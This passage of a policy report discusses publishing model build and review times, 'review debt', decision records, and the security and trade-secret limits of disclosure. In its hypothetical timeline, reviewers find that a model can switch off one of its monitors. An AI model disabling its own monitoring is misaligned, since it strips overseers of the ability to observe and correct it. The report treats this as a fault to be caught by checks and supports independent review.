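Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose that companies publish two numbers for each new generation of models. The first is the time from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The second is the time an independent team with full access needs to complete a review whose contents the team decided in advance.

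Neither number measures safety, and checking a model does not have to be faster than building it. The paper's greater concern is "review debt," which builds up when a company starts the next step before anyone has dealt with important questions from the last one. The paper calls for each company to publish a rule in advance stating which checks it must finish before continuing.

Suppose that a company starts training a model on 1 March, and that independent reviewers fix a list of 50 checks the same day.

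| Date | What happens | Checks complete |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Training starts | 0 of 50 |
| 1 June | Reviewers get full access to a nearly finished version | 0 of 50 |
| 29 June | The company is ready to release the model | 20 of 50 |
| 15 July | The company plans to start training a successor | 30 of 50 |
| 30 August | The reviewers finish | 50 of 50 |

Building takes 120 days, from 1 March to 29 June, and checking takes 90 days, from 1 June to 30 August. On the planned release date, 30 of the 50 checks are still unfinished, so the shorter checking time can give false reassurance.

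The company's published rule requires it to complete 15 of its 50 checks, those on catastrophic misuse and loss of control, before release, and all 50 before training a successor. On 29 June the reviewers have finished only 12 of the 15, so the company waits. They finish the other three on 20 July and discover that the model can switch off one of its monitors. Engineers repair the fault, and the reviewers confirm the repair on 27 July. The company releases the model that day, 28 days late, and starts training the successor on 30 August, 46 days late.

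The decision record for 29 June would show that a reviewer objected because three checks were missing, and that a named executive postponed the launch. If the executive had released the model anyway, the record would include the reason. If attackers later exploited the faulty monitor, investigators would know that the company had skipped the check that would have found the fault. If the harm came from something none of the 50 checks covered, the executive's decision might still have been reasonable.

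A company could manipulate both the build time and the review time. If it ignored the first month of training, the reported build time would fall from 120 days to 89. If it removed half the checks, the review would finish sooner but the model would be no safer. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want the supervisor to measure both times, keep the original logs, and publish any change in how it measures them.

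The numbers are more useful over several models because they can show a growing backlog. If a company produces a model every 60 days and one team needs 90 days to check each of them, each model waits 30 days longer than the one before. The fifth would wait 120 days before anyone began to check it. The company could hire a second team, slow down, or admit that it was releasing models nobody had fully reviewed.

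A thorough outside review can take as long as a company needs to launch its next version. METR's October assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks, and Claude Fable 5.2 came out about 10 weeks after 5.1. The comparison is only approximate because METR was studying the pace of the company's research rather than reviewing one model.

### Security, trade secrets and empty compliance

Besides exposing weak safeguards, disclosure can help spies, who could use a list of people able to approve a release to choose their targets. Charnock and colleagues distinguish training methods that shape a model's behaviour, which a company can usually describe safely, from specific safeguards, whose details attackers could use. Security is therefore a good reason to keep parts of a decision record private, but a poor one for hiding that the record exists, who made the decision or how long the review took.

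Trade secrets raise a similar problem, and the state laws let companies initially decide what to redact. Companies must keep the full version for five years, but this limits abuse only if somebody looks at it. A regulator could inspect a random sample of redactions each year to find unjustified ones without publishing any secrets. Fixed costs are another commercial concern, because a large company can absorb them more easily than a small competitor. SB 53 reduces this problem by placing most of its duties on companies above the revenue threshold.

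Companies may produce documents without changing their behaviour, and this worry is harder to answer. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect every laboratory to express support, most to publish something, and much of what they publish to be impossible to check. Charnock and colleagues warn that disclosure can even make matters worse, because staff may avoid examining their own practices if they must publish what they find, and a company may cite a rival's weaker rules to justify its own.

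Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest counting how many decisions changed after someone objected. A company that recorded 200 decisions and 40 objections in a year but changed nothing would need to explain why, although all the objections might have been wrong. A high count would not prove that the company was careful, since staff could raise trivial objections to inflate it. An evaluator with access to the full records could read a sample of the objections and judge whether they were serious and whether managers had answered them.
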